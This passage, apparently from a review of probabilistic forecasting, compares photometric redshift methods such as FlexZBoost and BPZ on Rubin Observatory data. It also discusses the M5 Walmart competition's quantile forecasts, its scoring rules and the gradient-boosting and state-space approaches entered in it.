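| BPZ, galaxy templates | 0.046 | 19.2% | 59% |

The last two methods compare the observed colours with those of model galaxies at different redshifts.

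FlexZBoost is clearly ahead, but all three measures use only the peak of each forecast distribution, so they test it as a point predictor. The researchers checked the full distributions with a plot of PIT values, a test that trainZ would also pass. The 2020 simulation is still the best evidence for the shape of FlexZBoost's densities.

The results also apply only to fairly bright galaxies. The faintest training galaxies were about seven times brighter than the faintest ones in the catalogue, and all the methods got worse beyond a redshift of about 1.2. In a different part of the sky, with only four colour bands, some learned methods predicted too many galaxies near a redshift of 0.7, a pattern learned from the training set. There, the peaks predicted by the local linear models matched the true distribution of redshifts best.

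In *Photometric Redshifts for Data Preview 2*, Charles, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem for the second release of Rubin data. They compiled reference redshifts for 2.7 million galaxies, more than half of them from a single survey. They limited how many galaxies the largest surveys could contribute at each combination of brightness and redshift, so that common types would not dominate training. For testing, they selected galaxies whose colours and brightness matched the full catalogue. They call the resulting catalogues "highly preliminary".

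FlexZBoost again had the smallest typical error, 0.033 with all six colour bands, according to *Multi-Method Machine Learning Classification of Astronomical Sources with Rubin Data Previews* (2026). But the observatory's data team expects to support only nearest neighbours and BPZ for this release, and leaves FlexZBoost to the research community.

Astronomers already use FlexZBoost's distributions to make decisions. The same 2026 classification project needed reliable examples of galaxies to train a program that classifies objects. It kept a galaxy only if half the width of FlexZBoost's central 68% interval was below 0.15 and the galaxy met limits on brightness and most likely redshift. A point prediction could not have provided the interval width. In the first data release, the most likely redshifts from FlexZBoost and nearest neighbours were within 0.1 of each other for 77% of the galaxies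 that passed. A narrow interval therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate distance, although the project mainly needed to know that the objects were galaxies.

Other projects use FlexZBoost because of its results on the first release. *Combining Rubin and Roman photometry and its implications for photometric redshift estimation* (2026) uses it to represent machine-learning methods in a study of simulated galaxies. *Weak-Lensing Shear Response for Photometric Redshift-Based Tomographic Binning* (2026) tests it alongside BPZ for sorting galaxies by distance, which astronomers need to do to measure how matter bends the light of more distant galaxies. This sorting can use only the peak of each predicted distribution.

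### Retail demand

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues ran the largest public test of distributional sales forecasts, a contest using Walmart data that they describe in *The M5 uncertainty competition* (2021). It covered 42,840 series of unit sales, from single products in single stores up to larger totals. Entrants forecast nine quantiles for each series, at levels 0.005, 0.025, 0.165, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.835, 0.975 and 0.995. The score was a weighted pinball loss, scaled to make large and small series comparable.

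Under the ordering rule for stock, the best order is the 0.835 quantile of demand if a missing unit costs about five times as much as a surplus one, and the 0.975 quantile if it costs 39 times as much. The pinball loss at these levels is then proportional to the retailer's cost, so M5 scored something close to a real decision. But the overall score also includes totals for which nobody places an order and quantile levels that don't match a given retailer's costs. No store ordered stock based on the contest forecasts.

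Gradient-boosted trees won the M5 forecasting competition. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) cites the winning team's account, which names the method in its title. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) reports that the winning entries beat the best benchmarks by more than 20%. These benchmarks were standard statistical methods such as exponential smoothing, which can forecast poorly for products that often go days without a sale.

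A better statistical model came much closer to the winner. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes an entry using a state-space model, which tracks hidden quantities such as the current level of sales and updates them after each observation. The entry finished sixth of 909 with a score of 0.162, compared with 0.154 for the winner and 0.159 for the runner-up. It also scored best of all entries for individual products in individual stores, the level at which shops restock their shelves. The contest is therefore good evidence that boosting can forecast many kinds of sales series well, but weaker evidence that it is the best choice for ordering stock.

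The ranking also depends on the score. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) converted the quantiles of the top 50 entries into full distributions and rescored them. Although both scores are proper, the log score favoured entries with wide forecasts and the CRPS favoured narrow ones. Part of the difference may come from the conversion, since nine quantiles don't determine a density. A retailer should therefore check that a contest's score reflects its own costs before copying the winner.

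Computing time matters when such forecasts run every day. The M5 dataset has tens of thousands of series, and the direct method in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) needs a separate LightGBM model for each quantile and each day ahead. Nine quantiles for 28 days would take 252 models. The alternative is to forecast each product's combined sales across several stores, divide the forecast among those stores in proportion to their usual shares, and calculate the quantiles from an assumed distribution.

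Suppose boosting predicts total sales of 50 units of a product, and one store usually sells a tenth of them. The store's expected sales are 5, and with a Poisson distribution the 0.975 quantile is 10. Splitting a total forecast this way takes far fewer models, but the trees no longer learn the spread of the store's sales. If those sales vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, an order of 10 will run out more often than planned.
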